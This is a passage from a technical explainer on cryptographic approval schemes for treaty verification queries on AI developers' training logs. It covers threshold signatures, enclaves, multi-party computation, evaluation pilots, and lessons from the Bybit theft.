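2. It hashes R, Y and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge.
3. It calculates z = r + c × s. The signature is the pair (R, z).

Anyone can check that g^z = R × Y^c. The nonce r hides the secret key s, since r could be any number. If the signer used the same nonce for two messages, an observer could subtract one z from the other and solve for s.

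FROST divides both r and s among the keyholders. A coordinator passes messages between them but holds no secret. The keyholders would sign the hash of the new verification query and its disclosure rule.

In the first round, each participating keyholder i picks two secret nonces, d_i and e_i, and sends the coordinator D_i = g^(d_i) and E_i = g^(e_i). In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of these values. Each keyholder then calculates:

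- a binding factor ρ_i, by hashing Y, the message, the full list and its own number i
- R, the product of D_i × E_i^(ρ_i) over all the participants
- the challenge c, by hashing R, Y and the message
- its signature share z_i = d_i + e_i × ρ_i + λ_i × s_i × c

Here s_i is the keyholder's share of the secret key and λ_i is its weight. The coordinator adds the signature shares to get z, and the signature is (R, z). The weighted key shares add up to s in this sum, so the result is an ordinary Schnorr signature even though no one has calculated s.

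Keyholders 1 and 3 from the small example can sign this way. Suppose the hashes give binding factors of 2 and 3 and a challenge of 4.

| | Keyholder 1 | Keyholder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the key, s_i | 5 | 1 |
| Weight, λ_i | 10 | 8 |
| Secret nonces, d_i and e_i | 4 and 12 | 10 and 5 |
| Values sent, D_i and E_i | 79 and 81 | 93 and 14 |
| Binding factor, ρ_i | 2 | 3 |
| Signature share, z_i | 7 | 6 |

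The product R is 64, and z is 7 + 6 = 13. A machine that has only the public key, 72, calculates that 8^13 and 64 × 72^4 both equal 30, so it accepts the signature.

The binding factors prevent a forgery that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr signatures. In those schemes, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the responses into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. In FROST, each response is valid for only one message and one list of nonces. Keyholders must also delete their nonces after use, because three responses made with the same pair of nonces would give an observer three equations in three unknowns, one of which is the keyholder's share of the key.

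The coordinator can't forge a signature, but it chooses the message to be signed. A keyholder's device should therefore sign only if the message matches the hash of the query that the keyholder reviewed. The coordinator can also delay a change by never starting a session. Connolly and colleagues note that a group can run FROST without a coordinator.

One bad signature share makes the signature invalid. The coordinator can find who sent it by testing each signature share against its sender's public value, g^(s_i), and can then start again without the keyholder whose share failed. If two of the seven keyholders send bad signature shares, each failed attempt exposes at least one of them, so signing succeeds by the third attempt. FROST has no test for a keyholder that doesn't reply, so the group has to set its own deadline.

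### Which signature shows who approved

A FROST signature does not show which five keyholders made it, whereas a list of separate signatures shows who approved. The coordinator and the signers know who took part, but the machine and the public cannot identify them from the signature.

A third tool, threshold decryption, uses a shared key to decrypt data instead of approving a change. The approval group could use it to keep the full list of training runs encrypted until five members agreed there was a reason to look.

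| | List of separate signatures | Threshold signature | Threshold decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see which keyholders approved | Anyone who sees the list | The coordinator and the signers | Whoever collects the keyholders' contributions |
| What the device must store | All n public keys and the number k | One public key | One public key, used to encrypt |
| What k colluders can do | Approve any query, with their names on it | Approve any query without showing who did it | Read any sealed data they can copy, without anyone knowing |

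Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call a scheme accountable if the signature identifies everyone who made it and the signers cannot make it appear that others signed. The plain list meets this definition, and Bitcoin users rely on it for accounts with several owners, but its size and the time needed to check it grow with k. Some other accountable schemes produce signatures much shorter than the list.

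With seven keyholders, the space saved by using a single signature hardly matters. An ordinary Ed25519 signature, a common Schnorr-type signature, takes 64 bytes, so five signatures take 320. A stronger reason to use a single public key is that it can stay the same when members change, while a list of keys has to be updated on every machine.

Keeping the approvers secret has advantages too. A small state in bloc C might vote for a query aimed at state A only if A couldn't find out. Boneh and Komlo designed signatures for this kind of situation. The signatures show the public only that enough keyholders signed, and a separate tracing key reveals who they were. Several parties can share the tracing key, so the group could require, say, a court and two members to agree before anyone used it. Such signatures need at least one bit per keyholder, which is trivial for a group of seven.

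Naming the signers seems the better default for changes to verification queries. The developers under inspection have a fair claim to know who agreed to reveal their records, and a named keyholder has to defend its decision.

### Why colluders can decrypt without leaving a trace

A common form of threshold decryption is based on ElGamal encryption. The sender picks a random r and sends g^r together with the message multiplied by Y^r. Each keyholder raises g^r to the power of its share of the key. Someone combines k of these results, using the same weights as before, to get Y^r, then divides the multiplied message by Y^r to recover the original.

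The colluders can do all of this on their own computers. A forged approval has no effect until someone gives it to a machine, where other keyholders may notice the new query. Secret decryption gives other keyholders no such chance, since the colluders only read a file. Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* that the colluders can even decrypt without showing each other their shares, by using secure multi-party computation.

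The colluders could also sell the ability to decrypt, at little risk to themselves. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2024), consider a buyer who bribes k keyholders. In common schemes, k keyholders can calculate everybody else's share, so they could frame innocent members by handing over their shares. More careful colluders would sell a decryption program that can't be traced to them.

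Threshold traitor tracing addresses this by giving the keyholders keys that leave identifiable traces in any such program. An investigator who gets hold of the program can feed it test messages, often deliberately malformed ones, and identify from its responses at least one keyholder who helped build it, without needing to read its code. The drawback is that each keyholder has to store a large key.

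Tracing has three weaknesses for an approval group. The first tracing scheme depended on a central authority with a secret tracing key, according to *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025), so the members would have to agree on whom to trust with it. Most schemes also identify only one colluder, and a scheme that exposed only the civil-society body G would do little to deter state A. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) showed that, with existing techniques, identifying nearly all colluders requires encrypted messages that grow with the threshold, though that growth is probably bearable when k is 5.

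The most serious weakness is that the investigator needs a program to test. Boneh, Partap and Rotem assume that a whistleblower will hand over whatever the buyer received, but they acknowledge that colluders could instead run an anonymous service that decrypts messages on request. Five keyholders who wanted to read a rival developer's records for themselves would not need to sell anything, so the investigator would have no program to trace.

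Other defences target decryption itself. Chiang and colleagues propose encryption in which decrypting a message also produces a proof that incriminates whoever did it. Benaloh and colleagues suggest putting the shares in secure enclaves that log every decryption and publish attestations of the log. This requires trusting the makers of the enclaves instead of the keyholders. A simpler precaution is to keep the sealed file at the developer's site, since colluders cannot decrypt a file they have never obtained.

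### What the security proofs assume

Connolly and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer than k keyholders. In a five-of-seven scheme, FROST is therefore meant to prevent forgery even if the attacker controls up to four keyholders.

Proofs also differ in when they assume the attacker chooses which keyholders to compromise. A static attacker chooses before the protocol begins, while an adaptive attacker can watch it run before choosing. Benaloh and colleagues proved the Belenios protocol secure only against static attackers. Intelligence services would be adaptive, perhaps waiting to see which keyholder had the weakest security. However, the difference is small for a group of seven. There are only 35 ways to choose four of the seven members, so a proof can include a guess of the attacker's choice that is right at least one time in 35. For security defined as a game against an attacker,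 this turns static security into adaptive security but loses about 5 bits of security out of a typical 128.

An attacker may also collect shares one at a time over several years. A security proof that assumes at most four keyholders are ever corrupted no longer applies once the attacker has a fifth share, even if the first four keyholders have since repaired their systems. Refreshing the shares makes old ones useless. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, extends this to signatures that identify their signers.

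Network delays can stop FROST from finishing, but they don't help anyone forge a signature. The signers' messages don't need to be secret, though the coordinator must know who sent each one to identify a bad signer. Key generation is more demanding. The keyholders need private channels for their shares, a public record that looks the same to everyone, and a deadline after which a missing share counts as withheld.

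FROST assumes the key was created honestly, since its specification leaves key generation open apart from an appendix on using a trusted dealer. The keyholders also need a way to verify each other's identities before they can set up private channels. If one authority certifies every keyholder's identity, it can impersonate any of them. In Verificatum, another election system, the suggested procedure is for keyholders to bring their laptops to a meeting and compare hashes of their files in person. Rival states could do the same, and it would require little compared with the rest of the scheme.

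### NIST's call and the quantum problem

An attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public key in FROST, or in any other scheme that relies on the same one-way operation. The attacker could then sign without any keyholder's help, so raising the threshold would make no difference.

NIST, the US standards agency, plans to disallow its current quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, warn that this will eventually apply to threshold versions, although combining them with a quantum-resistant scheme could remain acceptable. Their call invites teams to submit threshold schemes for public study. Teams must prove that their schemes withstand keyholders who actively break the rules, but for adaptive attackers a reasoned technical argument is enough. Threshold versions of NIST's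 own signatures must produce output that passes the ordinary check, so a machine would not need special software to accept it.

The call is still at an early stage. NIST had received 60 preliminary proposals by the end of its third round of talks on 13 October 2026. One is for FROST, and three teams, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature that NIST has already standardised. Complete submissions were originally due by 19 October, but NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the talks. It planned a first report on the submissions for around 2027, and the call is meant to gather reference material, so a standard for threshold ML-DSA is probably some years away.

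An approval group that wanted quantum resistance now could use a list of separate ML-DSA signatures. At the smallest standard size, five of them take about 12 kilobytes, nearly 40 times as much as five Ed25519 signatures but still negligible for a machine that runs a few queries a year. Threshold decryption is the more urgent problem. A forged signature is useful only while machines still accept the old key, but someone who copies an encrypted list of training runs today can keep it until a quantum computer can open it.

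## Making the machine run only approved queries

Approval by five keyholders protects the log only if the machine that reads it will not run unapproved queries. The keyholders also have to decide exactly what they are signing, because an approved program can reveal far more than they expected if someone else can change its settings.

### What the signature must cover

Six things determine what a verification query reveals, and anyone who can change one of them without approval can get around the signature.

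| Item | What someone could do by changing only this |
|---|---|
| Query code | Return a different fact, or the whole log |
| Numerical limits | Lower 10^26 to find smaller runs, or raise it to hide large ones |
| Recipients | Send the answers to a government outside the treaty |
| Frequency | Ask every day instead of every three months, and learn almost exactly when a run passed the limit |
| Input data | Point the query at a log that leaves out a data centre |
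| Software patches | Alter the operating system under the query so that it copies the log |

A simple remedy is to put all six into one file, called the package, and have the keyholders sign its hash. The package contains the query's code, its limits, the disclosure rule and the hashes of the other software on the machine. It can't contain future log entries, but it can list the public keys of the devices whose records the query accepts. Changing any item invalidates the signature.

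The package also needs a version number, because a signature stays valid even if the signers change their minds. If the group approved the list of training runs and later withdrew its approval, anyone who had kept the old package could load it again. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar risk with AI chips, whose owner could attest to having the latest rules and then secretly go back to older ones. The machine can prevent old packages from being reloaded by storing the highest version number it has accepted and refusing any package with a lower one.

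### How a new query can pass as a parameter change

Collecting five signatures for every small adjustment would be slow. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that updating the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust values in a parameter file within a set range. However, a single number in that file can affect a verification query more than all the code does.

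Suppose five of the seven keyholders approve a compromise version of the proposed query that lists only training runs above 10^26 operations. The limit is stored in a parameter file, and any four keyholders can change it to any value from 10^24 to 10^28. C (the bloc of smaller states), D (the agency), and F and G (the civil-society bodies) then lower it to 10^24. States A and B and the industry body E could have blocked a new query with this limit, which would have needed five approvals, but they cannot block a parameter change that needs only four.

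A developer with 25,000 chips of the kind in the example could complete about three runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or about 315 runs of 10^24, so the list could become a hundred times longer. If the signature and the attestation covered only the query's code, both would still match, because the code would be the same.

Restricting the size of each change doesn't solve the problem. If the four keyholders could at most halve the limit each time, seven changes would still take it from 10^26 to about 8 × 10^23. A fixed range of allowed values is better, but even a narrow range lets them ask several questions about the same run. The group could instead treat a change as a parameter change only if it cannot affect what anyone learns. Changes to the amount of memory the query may use would pass this test, but changes to the limit, the recipients or the frequency would not.

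### A threshold for each kind of change

The approval group could use three thresholds:

| Change | Approvals needed (of 7) | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to software that handles the log only in encrypted form | 4 | 4 |
| New query, limit or disclosure rule, or patch to software that can read the log | 5 | 3 |
| Change to the approval rules, including the list of keyholders | 6 | 2 |

The lowest threshold makes urgent repairs easier, but by the earlier estimate it makes capture about 30 times more likely than a threshold of five does. The lower threshold is acceptable only if the patch can't reach the readable log. A machine can restrict which part of the system a patch replaces, though it can't determine whether the patch is harmless. For example, four keyholders could replace the program that sends encrypted files over the network, since that program has no access to their contents.

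Changes to the approval rules need the highest threshold because they can undo the other thresholds. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change who approves later updates and how many votes each kind needs. If four keyholders could change the rules, they could lower the threshold for new queries to four and then pass any query they liked. The machine must also block queries from writing to the file that holds the approval rules. Otherwise, five keyholders could approve a query that replaced the list of members.

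With separate signatures, the machine needs only the seven public keys and the three thresholds. A threshold signature is less convenient here because the keyholders fix its threshold when they create the key. Three thresholds would therefore require three shared keys, and every keyholder would need a share of each. With either method, the signed message should state the kind of change, so that nobody can present four signatures on a patch as approval for something else.

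### A device that checks the signature

The most direct lock is a device that checks the approvals before it loads a query. In the flexHEG design, this would be the second processor inside the tamper-proof case. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the count, and with a version check added the whole process is:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the keyholders' public keys and the thresholds in the device.
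2. Someone delivers the package and its signatures. A memory stick will do, so the device doesn't need an internet connection.
3. The device calculates the package's hash.
4. It takes each signature in turn, skips any signer who is not on the list or whom it has already counted, and checks the signature against that signer's public key.
5. Once it has counted enough valid signers, it checks that the version number is higher than the last one. If so, it loads the package. Otherwise it keeps the current query.

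The check for repeated signers is easy to overlook. Without it, one keyholder could submit its own signature five times.

The developer holds the device and may want to defeat it. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access can make an unprotected device accept software with no valid signature. The case must therefore either show signs of tampering or disable the device when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the top rating under the US standard for such protection, and it is unclear whether any of them would withstand an attack by a state.

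Building the full flexHEG system would also take time. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million, which could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit existing chips easily. They estimate that if chip makers had to build the system into new designs, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.

A verification query could use something much simpler, such as one signature-checking device per data centre that reads the developer's log. This would be cheaper than modifying every chip, but the developer's own machines would write the log. Feeding false data to the flexHEG processor would be harder because the processor would measure the chip's work directly.

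### An enclave that gets the key after proving its code

A second option lets any software start but keeps the log encrypted until the enclave has shown what it is running. It requires a custodian for the decryption key:

1. The developer encrypts the log and gives the decryption key to the custodian.
2. The enclave starts up and hashes each layer of its software before running it. It also creates a new pair of keys for the session.
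3. The custodian sends the enclave a random number. The enclave replies with an attestation that contains this number, the hashes and the session's public key.
4. The custodian checks the chip maker's signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with those in the package that five keyholders signed.
5. If they match, the custodian encrypts the decryption key with the session's public key and sends it to the enclave.
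6. The enclave decrypts the log, runs the query, releases the permitted answer and erases the rest.

The random number prevents someone from reusing an old attestation, and the session key ensures that only the enclave that produced the attestation can open the reply. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) uses both techniques but has no custodian. Each party checks the attestation for itself before sending its data.

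If the developer keeps the decryption key, nobody else can read the log, but the developer can refuse any query, even one that all seven keyholders approved. If the keyholders hold the key in shares, five of them can decrypt any copy of the log they obtain. Another enclave could hold the key, but it would have the same weaknesses as the first.

The custodian also needs to know which software a hash represents. *Double Blind Evals* recommends reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. If the developer's version contained something extra, a single honest keyholder could expose it by compiling the code. The reproducible build has to cover the operating system as well as the query. If the operating system allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the query after the custodian had checked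 the hash.

The usual estimate is that enclaves slow computation by less than 5 per cent, and several cloud companies already rent them.

### Data split among the keyholders

Secure multi-party computation does not require a trusted machine. The developer splits each number in the log into shares, and the keyholders calculate the answer without combining the shares.

Suppose there are three keyholders and the log records two training runs of 4 and 9 units, where a unit is 10^25 operations. For each number, the developer picks random shares that add up to it modulo 101.

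| | Keyholder 1 | Keyholder 2 | Keyholder 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 37 | 50 | 18 | 4 |
| Second run | 61 | 22 | 27 | 9 |
| Sum | 98 | 72 | 45 | 13 |

To find the developer's total computing use, the group takes these steps:

1. The developer sends each keyholder its two shares.
2. Each keyholder checks the hash of the program and decides whether to take part.
3. Each keyholder adds its own two shares.
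4. The keyholders send their sums to the recipient, who adds them and gets 13.

Even if two of the three keyholders pool their shares, they cannot work out the size of either run. The keyholders approve the query by taking part in the calculation, so no machine has to check a signature. If any one of them refuses, the calculation stops.

Checking whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations takes more work, because the comparison involves multiplying shared numbers, which the keyholders can't do separately. They have to exchange messages that hide the numbers behind random values. This should be manageable for a log of a few hundred runs, but running a large AI model this way would be far slower than running it in an enclave.

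Requiring all seven keyholders to take part would make the system as prone to deadlock as a unanimity rule. The group could use Shamir's five-of-seven shares instead, but then the simplest way of multiplying no longer works. If each keyholder multiplies its shares of two numbers, the results lie on a polynomial of twice the original degree. Five-of-seven shares use degree four, so the product has degree eight. Determining it takes nine points, and there are only seven keyholders. Degree three would work, but any four keyholders could then read the log. Other methods avoid this limit but require more preparation and more messages.

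A five-of-seven version has the same weakness as threshold decryption, because any five keyholders could secretly work out the contents of the log. A developer in state A would also have to send shares of its log to state B, and it might refuse unless reading them required A's help.

### What each design trusts

| | Signature-checking device | Enclave with key release | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
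| Must be trustworthy | The device's maker and its case | The chip's maker, the key's custodian and the software | Enough of the keyholders |
| Main cost | New hardware and years of development | Code review and under 5 per cent of speed | Many messages, with enough keyholders online |
| Who could bypass approval | The maker, or anyone who opens the case undetected | The maker working with the machine's operator, or anyone who steals an attestation key | Keyholders who pool enough shares |
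| What five colluding keyholders could do | Load any query, with a record on the device | Load any query, with a record in the attestation | Read the log in secret, if five shares are enough |

The records in the last row are useful only if the other keyholders see them, so the machine should send all seven keyholders the hash of every package it loads. Otherwise, five of them could sign a second query and run it without telling the other two.

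The hardware manufacturer can get around the first two designs. Devices with secure boot normally accept system software signed by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's key still works after the approval group takes over, the manufacturer can replace the program that counts the approvals. The device should require the keyholders' approval for the manufacturer's updates too, although this wouldn't stop the manufacturer from hiding a backdoor in the device before delivery. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and having the device act on their majority vote.

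With an enclave, the maker certifies the key that signs each chip's attestations. It could certify a key that it kept for itself, then use it to state falsely that an ordinary computer was running the approved query. A custodian who believed the statement would release the decryption key. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the remaining protection is that the hardware maker and the computer's operator would have to collude. That protection is reasonable for a company that rents a computer from a cloud provider, but weaker between states. If state A had legal authority over both the chip maker and the data centre's owner, it could order them to cooperate. Raising the approval threshold from five to six would not prevent this.

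If the same query runs in enclaves on chips from two makers and the inspectors accept only matching answers, one dishonest maker can't falsify the result. But both enclaves have to decrypt the log, so either maker could leak it. To keep the log secret as well, the developer could split it between the enclaves and have them use multi-party computation. A maker who broke into its own chip would then see only meaningless shares, but the system would have the drawbacks of both enclaves and multi-party computation.

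### The trial with UK AISI and Anthropic

The enclave design has had the most practical testing. In 2024 OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, ran a trial with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and AISI jointly approved a test of a model.

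A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions. The researcher then submitted the code with policies on which data it could use, how it would run and who would receive the results. Staff at both organisations reviewed all the code and signed it. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud computer with an NVIDIA H100 chip. It received the real model and questions over an encrypted connection, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

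The trial tested the procedure more than the protection, because neither organisation had a secret at stake. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's architecture, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could see the evaluation code. The trial didn't test large clusters of chips, where the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model.

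Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and preparation and approval took the other 96 per cent or so. Beers and Toner give a less precise figure of under two hours for the run itself. Agreement was also unusually easy because the two organisations wanted the trial to succeed and the test used five questions. Seven keyholders reviewing a query about a rival's training runs would need far longer.

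### The Gemini evaluation

Two evaluations in 2026 used real secrets. Google DeepMind announced them on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are not public. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

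In the *Double Blind Evals* procedure, code runs only after both the model's owner and the evaluator have approved it. Whichever side launches the enclave can turn it off but gets no other special powers. The evaluations ran on an H100 enclave in Google's cloud, and PySyft handled the approvals. The AILuminate prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had processed them before.

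According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses. In an ordinary test through Google's servers, the evaluators would have had to rely on contracts and on Google's promise not to store their prompts.

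Each side may also want to hide parts of its code. The procedure lets a party black out some lines if software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Designers could restrict verification queries in the same way. This would stop a query from copying the log over the network, but not from revealing too much in its answer.

The Gemini evaluation didn't fully meet this standard. AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code, because rewriting Google's software to use only open components would have taken too much work. The source code of the enclave's operating system was public, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build because the build process used private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation.

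Google therefore owned the model, provided the cloud and verified the attestation. Intel and NVIDIA made the protected chips, so Google did not control every part, but the evaluators still had to trust the company they were hiding their prompts from. They could reasonably accept this for a safety benchmark, but state B could not accept it for a query about state A's developers and would want to verify the attestations itself.

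The two projects showed that two organisations can make an enclave run only code that both have approved. In each project, both organisations had to consent to a single job. Neither project tested a five-of-seven rule, a standing query that the parties later amend, or a participant who tried to cheat.

### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Researchers published several new attacks on commercial enclaves in 2025 and 2026. Some worked through software on the host computer, and chip makers could respond with patches. Others needed physical access and fairly cheap equipment, and in some cases the researchers recovered keys used to sign attestations. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against such physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne made the same point about NVIDIA's enclaves in 2025.

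The developer under inspection usually owns the data centre where verification queries run, so inspectors cannot argue, as cloud customers can, that an attacker is unlikely to get inside. The developer already knows what is in its own log, so the main danger is a false answer. With a stolen attestation key, it could report "no" from an ordinary computer and claim that the approved query had produced the answer. If the machine were at the inspectors' site instead, the main danger would be that the inspectors broke into it and read the log. Rival parties therefore have reason to keep the machine under joint guard, with seals and cameras, at either site.

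The keyholders can also limit the damage from a stolen key. They could register the chips that run the query and reject attestations from all others, so a key stolen from a chip elsewhere would be useless. They could also require the developer to keep a sealed copy of each log, so they could rerun old queries on a safer machine if someone later discovered a weakness. Without these copies, a newly published attack would cast doubt on every answer the old machine had produced.

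Only the manufacturer can write patches for the lowest layers of a chip, and their code is usually secret. Because these patches run beneath the query, they fall in the tier that needs five approvals, but none of the keyholders can check what they do. After a serious attack on the chip becomes public, the group can approve a patch it cannot read, keep using a chip with a known weakness, or suspend the query until it has replaced the chip. If it suspends the query, the inspectors get no answers in the meantime.

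## Checking a proposed query before approving it

Five valid signatures on a package prove only that five keyholders' keys signed its hash. The keyholders may not have read the query, or even known which package they were signing. A hash looks like random text, so a keyholder can't tell from it whether the package makes a harmless repair or copies the whole log. Each keyholder therefore has to find out what the package does before signing, and then check that the hash it signs belongs to that package.

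### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet used only for occasional large transfers. The wallet ran on software from the provider Safe, and at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction. On 21 February the signers approved what looked like a scheduled transfer to the hot wallet that handles daily withdrawals. Bybit (2025) said that day that an attacker had masked the signing screen and taken more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about the same sum.

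The attack began at Safe, 17 days before the theft:

1. On 4 February the attackers tricked a Safe developer into downloading a malicious project disguised as an investment simulator, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, which reports the findings of the investigators Sygnia.
2. From 5 to 17 February they used credentials stolen from the developer's computer to work inside Safe's cloud systems, keeping to the developer's usual hours.
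3. On 19 February, at 15:29 UTC, they replaced a file on Safe's website. The time comes from the security firm Verichains, quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025).
4. On 21 February, at 14:13 UTC, Bybit made its next transaction from the wallet, and the altered file took effect. Bybit's first statement said it had noticed the theft at about 12:30 UTC, so one of the two times must be wrong.

According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the altered file worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them went to sign a transfer, the code saved its details, sent the signer's wallet a different transaction to sign, and then put the original details back beside the new signature. The next signer probably saw the intended transfer on the website.

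The substituted transaction made the wallet run a program written by the attackers, which changed the address from which the wallet loaded its rules. The transaction itself moved no money, but once it had the three signatures, the attackers controlled those rules and could empty the wallet without anyone else's approval.

The signers' own wallets may have displayed the real transaction, but it would have been hard to recognise. Rivas and colleagues think the most important difference was in a field called "operation", which contained a 1 instead of the usual 0. Most of the rest of the transaction was long strings of characters. Bybit had also approved a genuine transaction of the same type in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it. The public may never learn what each signer saw, because Bybit has decided not to release its full report, according to UA.News' *Bybit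 crypto exchange will not release report on $1.46 billion hack*.

Three signatures gave Bybit little more protection than one, because all the signers relied on the same website. In *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) state more generally that a group can endorse a malicious request if every member trusts the same compromised approval service. Their design requires every group large enough to sign to include an honest member who checks independently. Under a five-of-seven rule, three such keyholders are enough to form a blocking group, because the other four cannot reach five signatures without one of them. If only two checked for themselves, one false screen could deceive the other five into approving the change.

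Syed and colleagues wrote in response to a larger theft, from the exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance estimated the total impact at about $6.3 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). Binance's preliminary investigation suggests that the attacker used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals, and found no evidence that private keys had leaked.

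### Six steps before signing

An approval group could require each keyholder to complete six steps. The examples come from the proposal to list every training run above 10^24 operations.

| Step | Failure it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read a plain-language statement of purpose | The query collects more than its purpose needs | The aim is to find divided projects, but the list includes every small experiment |
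| Read the source code | The program does something the statement leaves out | One line adds the site's name to each entry |
| Rebuild the program independently | The compiled file doesn't match the source | The file contains an extra routine that copies the log |
| Run trials on invented data | The code contains an honest mistake | A run that continues past 31 December appears twice |
| Estimate what the answer leaks | The query works as described but reveals too much | A year's list shows how fast the developer is experimenting |
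| Sign on a device that shows what it is signing | Someone has swapped the package after the review | The website shows the list query, but the signature covers a new set of keyholders |

The statement of purpose should explain why a smaller answer would not be enough. The proposed list is meant to catch projects divided into smaller runs. Once the proposer has stated this purpose, another keyholder could suggest a narrower query, which returns "yes" if runs of between 10^25 and 10^26 operations add up to more than 10^26 within six months. This query would miss a project divided into even smaller runs, and a busy developer could trigger it with unrelated work, but it would reveal one word instead of a list.

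Reviewers of the source code need to trace which parts of the log the program reads and how each part can affect the answer. A dishonest author could hide information in the order of a list. Ten runs can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so their order could encode any number up to about 3.6 million, and the answer would still comply with the disclosure rule. Making the program sort the list by date prevents this. Any condition that names a particular site or developer also needs an explanation. The altered file in the Bybit theft used a short list of wallet addresses to pick out its target.

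Each keyholder should also compile the source code into the file that the machine runs and compare hashes. This requires a reproducible build. Ordinary builds often produce a different file each time because the compiler records the date, a folder name or the order in which it read the source files. The build instructions have to fix these details, along with the exact versions of the compiler and any third-party code. If the hashes differ, the keyholder should not sign until someone has explained why.

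Matching hashes don't rule out hidden code added by the compiler. If all seven keyholders downloaded the same tampered compiler, they would all get the same hash. Some of them should therefore build the compiler from its source code, using a different compiler.

Reviewers test the query on invented logs that include edge cases, such as a run of exactly 10^24 operations or a site with no runs. They can also change one record at a time to see whether the answer changes. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes prototypes for OpenMined that included a workspace where an evaluator could run code on mock data before submitting it for approval.

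Trials cannot rule out a hidden trigger. Safe's altered website would have worked normally for a tester using another company's wallet. A query written to misbehave at one real site would likewise pass every trial that used invented site names, so the reviewers still have to read the code.

Reviewers can find an upper limit on how much a query leaks by counting its possible answers. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so the current query, which runs every three months, reveals at most four bits a year about each developer. The proposed list includes each run's date, with 365 possible values in a year, and its chip count, with up to 25,000 possible values for the developer in the earlier example. Together these reveal up to about 23 bits per run, or roughly 7,300 bits a year if the developer completes 315 runs. Giving only the quarter and sorting the chip counts into five size bands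 would reduce the yearly limit to about 1,400 bits.

These figures don't measure how sensitive the bits are. A single "yes" could reveal the fact a developer most wants to hide, so reviewers also have to consider what a rival could infer from the answer.

### Signing the right package

Bybit's signers could have studied the intended transfer carefully and still signed the wrong one. To avoid this, the signing device should calculate the package's hash from the complete file. In Syed and colleagues' design, signers must also calculate the hash from the exact data and not trust one supplied by the service that made the request. The keyholder's staff also calculate the hash on a separate computer when they rebuild the query, and the person who signs compares the two hashes.

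A standard 256-bit hash is usually written as 64 characters, and an official might check only the first and last four. Those eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker with an ordinary computer could try enough variants of a harmful package to find one that matches all eight. The official therefore needs to compare all 64 characters or have the device do it.

The device should also display, in words, what kind of change the package makes. At Bybit, whether the transaction moved money or replaced the wallet's rules depended on a 0 or a 1 in a field that few people would understand. The approval group would face the same danger from a package that looked like a small repair but replaced the list of keyholders.

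Better screens give limited protection if the software underneath allows almost anything. Some hardware wallets can display the separate fields of a message, but Rivas and colleagues point out that the message format Bybit's wallet used has no way to describe one instruction nested inside another. They suggest that Bybit would have been safer with a simpler wallet that could make only the transfers it needed. Designers of verification queries could similarly use a small programming language limited to little more than reading agreed parts of the log and adding and comparing numbers.

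### Two safe answers that reveal a third

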